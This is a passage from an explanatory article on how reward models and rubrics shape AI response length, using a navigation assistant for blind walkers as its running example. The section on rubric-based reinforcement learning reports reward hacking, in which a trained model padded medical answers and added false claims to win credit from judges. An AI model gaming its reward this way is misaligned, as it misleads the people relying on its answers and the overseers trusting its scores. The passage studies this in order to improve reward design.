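| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
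| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When people had preferred the shorter response, the ordinary Gemma model was right less than half the time. The correction fixed this with almost no loss in overall accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to label pairs for DPO, the correction cut the trained model's responses from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

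Zhao and colleagues question whether preferences should be independent of length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some explicitly ask for detail. After the correction, the Qwen model wrongly ranked 26% of the pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, up from 19%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this increase to the loss of a shortcut, which probably explains much of it. But the data don't record why people chose the longer response, so the correction may also have removed some justified preferences for detail. Correction can also go too far, as apparently happened with the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* that preferred concise wrong answers to padded correct ones.

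A length-neutral reward removes an incentive to pad without rewarding brevity. A walking assistant trained this way would learn to give short warnings only if the preference data came from people who wanted them.

### Judging whether each step is needed

A token count can't distinguish a necessary step from a repeated one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to make this distinction in mathematics by rating solutions for conciseness. To create the training data, they had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite each of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a large set of problems twice, once more concisely and once more redundantly. Another large model rated the rewrites for conciseness from 0.1 to 1. The researchers kept the concise rewrites with high ratings and the redundant ones with low ratings, which left 65,878 examples, and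 used most of them for training.

During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response with conciseness score c is

R′ = R · [1 + α · c · (s + d)]

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term s falls from 1 to 0.37 over the course of training. The term d rises from 1 to 2.72 as the share of correct answers in the group increases, so conciseness counts for more on easy problems. Suppose α is 1 and half the answers in a group are correct. At the start of training, a correct answer with a conciseness score of 0.9 earns 3.38, one with a score of 0.3 earns 1.79, and a wrong answer earns 0. By the end, the two correct answers earn 2.82 and 1.61.

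A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward averaged 42.5% on five tests, with 597 tokens per response. Training on correctness alone gave 39.3% with 745 tokens, and training with Kimi k1.5's length term gave 35.9% with 424. The gain in accuracy came from only two tests: a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 42.5% to 55.0%, and a set of science questions, where it rose from 29.8% to 36.9%. The score fell from 78.2% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 39.2% to 37.7% on a set of olympiad problems. The reduction in length is better established, since responses became shorter on all five tests.

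It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the learned scorer. The length-based rewards in the comparison can change the reward for wrong answers, while the conciseness reward applies only to correct ones. When Wang and colleagues added the conciseness score regardless of correctness, the correctness reward on validation problems fell by 9.8%. They did not compare their scorer with a token count applied only to correct answers, such as Arora and Zanette's, which would have isolated the scorer's effect.

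The scorer doesn't fully ignore length either, because the instructions for the original ratings included "minimizing token length" and lower ratings for "additional confirmation or verification". However, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* found that steps that checked a result were more common in correct attempts for several models, so a policy trained against this scorer might learn to leave out checks that catch mistakes.

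### Replacing word overlap in long answers

WalkVLM-LR's Accuracy Reward depends on whether each word is in the same position as in the annotation. Li and colleagues at the University of Maryland built PrefBERT, a small model with 150 million parameters, to replace word overlap as a reward for long answers. It takes a reference answer and a response together as input and predicts a quality rating between 0 and 1. They trained it on about 19,000 examples from two existing datasets, with ratings from 1 to 5.

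They then used GRPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with four different rewards. The prompts included questions from Reddit and general instructions. GPT-4 and human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored at least 4. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing vectors for words instead of the words themselves.

| Reward | GPT-4's ratings | Human ratings | Average words |
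|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| General reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the models trained on ROUGE-L or BERTScore below the untrained model. Training on the general reward model, which has about 20 times as many parameters as PrefBERT, produced responses averaging 710 words. GPT-4 rated these responses slightly above those from the model trained with PrefBERT, but people rated them below the untrained model's.

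Four of the researchers rated the responses without knowing which model had written each one. Their overall figure for PrefBERT, 51.0%, is lower than its figure on each of the three datasets (55% to 60%), so the published table must contain a mistake. On each dataset, though, PrefBERT did at least as well as the other rewards and the untrained model.

Like ROUGE, PrefBERT needs a reference answer for every training prompt. It also seems to reward formatting, because the share of the model's responses with headings, lists or similar markup rose from 29% before training to 81% after. The raters often found formatted responses easier to read, but the formatting would be no use to someone listening to a reminder. PrefBERT learned mainly from medium and long answers, so it might also fail to penalise a seven-word warning with "left" in place of "right".

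### Scoring descriptions for blind walkers

After their study with blind and low-vision participants, Kim and colleagues built VL-GUIDE-S, a model that scores navigation descriptions. Unlike WalkVLM-LR's formulas, it uses the photograph as input, so it can score a description higher for mentioning an obstacle that the annotator overlooked.

They started with a general vision-language model and trained it to predict people's overall ratings of how well images and texts match. They then froze the model and fitted a linear formula that turns its internal representation of a photograph and description into separate scores for the seven qualities the sighted annotators had rated, from accuracy of direction to conciseness. The formula takes little compute to fit and use. On another dataset, replacing it with a small neural network raised accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.6%.

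VL-GUIDE-S matched human ratings more closely than an earlier model that also gives several scores. Its versions took 4 to 11 hours on a job that took the earlier model 51 days. In a general test where one of two captions doesn't match the image, a 2-billion-parameter version chose the correct caption 98.0% of the time. That test doesn't involve directions, so it doesn't show that VL-GUIDE-S would notice a bicycle on the wrong side.

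The separate scores came from about 1,570 training examples rated by GPT-4o mini, although people rated the test examples. The blind and low-vision participants had found GPT-4o mini's general warnings about cars and pedestrians unhelpful. If the model rated such warnings highly, VL-GUIDE-S may have learned to do so too.

Kim and colleagues tested VL-GUIDE-S as an evaluator, not as a training reward. Using it as a reward would push a policy toward descriptions that it scores too highly, which is a harder test than scoring text that wasn't optimized for it. Designers would also have to choose weights for the separate scores, and the participants disagreed about how to balance detail against brevity.

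### Rubrics and the reward for saying more

A rubric is a list of criteria for an AI judge to check, like the medical checklists that Ryu and colleagues used, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the response meets. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, a response also earns credit for avoiding each listed fault:

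R = (weights of good points present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

For the bicycle scene, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the bicycle, 5 for the correct side, 3 for saying which way to move, and 2 for leaving out irrelevant scenery. The seven-word reminder would score 15/15, or 1. The forty-word description would score 13/15, or 0.87, losing only 2 points for mentioning the trees and the distant people. "Careful." would score 2/15, or 0.13, because it leaves out irrelevant scenery.

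Rubrics like this one mostly reward a response for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to content or formatting that should be present, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't foresee every way it might ramble or mislead.

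A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical questions with a fairly reliable judge. When three leading models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's responses to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. Longer responses tended to meet more of the criteria that require specific content, but not more of the other criteria.

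A weaker judge made the problem worse. By the end of a run judged by GPT-4o mini, the three leading models unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With the more reliable judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini had often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion.

Rubric rewards can shorten or lengthen responses. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that answers to health questions averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics, and 364 after training on its own more general criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit when researchers removed the length penalty from a rubric-based reward. The effect must depend partly on the criteria and on how long the model's responses were before training.

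A judge with a rubric does not necessarily favour length itself. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended exam questions, then had the same six grade all the answers. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, possibly because incomplete answers tend to be short. But the configurations that wrote longer answers did not score higher overall. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judge still had the official answer, while removing both made the grades higher and less consistent. Nobody trained the writers against these grades, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens when a policy can raise its reward by adding text.

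Evaluators can correct for length after grading, as length-controlled AlpacaEval does. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, now has length-adjusted scores. The top entry on LLMReference's *HealthBench* leaderboard, a preview of GPT-5.6, averaged 1,764 characters per response and scored 55.6 before the adjustment and 57.0 after it. The score presumably rose because the responses were shorter than some standard length.

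An adjustment of this kind makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't identify which sentences are padding, and shorter responses are not necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that shortening a rubric-trained medical model's responses by 42% left their appropriateness rating unchanged. Combining many small criteria into a few broader ones did help. Blinded judges preferred the model trained this way in 83% of decided comparisons on medicine and 79% on science, under the same 2,048-token limit.

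Another remedy is to subtract points for false content, which makes it risky for a model to pad its answer with doubtful claims. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compares ordinary scoring, in which a response either meets a criterion or doesn't, with a version that also gives negative credit for incorrect statements. Training with the second version produced lower rewards but higher scores on medical tests, averaging 51.5 compared with 49.3. The paper's full method also produced the shortest responses of all the variants.

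### Letting the user set the length

A simple alternative is to let users say how long a response they want, since only they know. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow such requests. It combined 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and asked for exactly, at most or at least the given number of words.

They measured the error as a share of the requested length, D = (actual − requested) / requested. For exact requests, the score is

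- 100 · e^(5D) if the response is too short,
- 100 · e^(−2D) if it is too long.

If the user asks for 20 words, a 16-word response scores 37 and a 24-word response scores 67. Zhang and colleagues penalized short responses more because a reader can delete extra text. A listener can't, so a benchmark for spoken reminders might reasonably penalize long responses more.

Only three of the 26 models scored at least 60 on requests for an exact length, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. Nineteen scored above 90 on upper limits, which are easier because any shorter response complies. An upper limit is also what a walking assistant would usually need.

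When Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to report the length of their own responses, the models typically underestimated it after requests for short responses and overestimated it after requests for long ones. This matches their errors in following length targets, since they tended to exceed short targets and fall short of long ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

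*Length Value Model* (2026) adapts the test by keeping the tasks but stating the limits in each model's own tokens, because tokens determine how much computation a response takes. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with the original test's scores. Developers can also train models to follow length requests, as Aggarwal and Welleck did for reasoning traces with L1. *LARFT* (2026) does this for ordinary writing, using 8,732 examples with requested lengths from 10 to 4,000 words.

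A product can store the request as a setting, so the walker doesn't have to repeat it. She could choose short warnings while moving and longer descriptions while standing still. Kim and colleagues suggest adapting their evaluator to whether someone uses a cane or a guide dog, how experienced they are, and how crowded the place is.

An assistant could also learn her preferences from her behaviour, but that evidence is ambiguous. If she interrupts a reminder, it may have been too long, or she may already have heard what she needed. Even a correctly inferred preference may have little effect, because in *Why Bother Me Again?* the models' default behaviour was difficult to override. A length setting also doesn't determine which facts the model keeps, so a model limited to eight words can still use them on the trees.

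*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, drops much of the detailed written guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and that a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that person values. When a user doesn't specify a length, the length of the answer then depends on how training shaped the model's judgement, so a reward model biased towards long answers could still make them the default.
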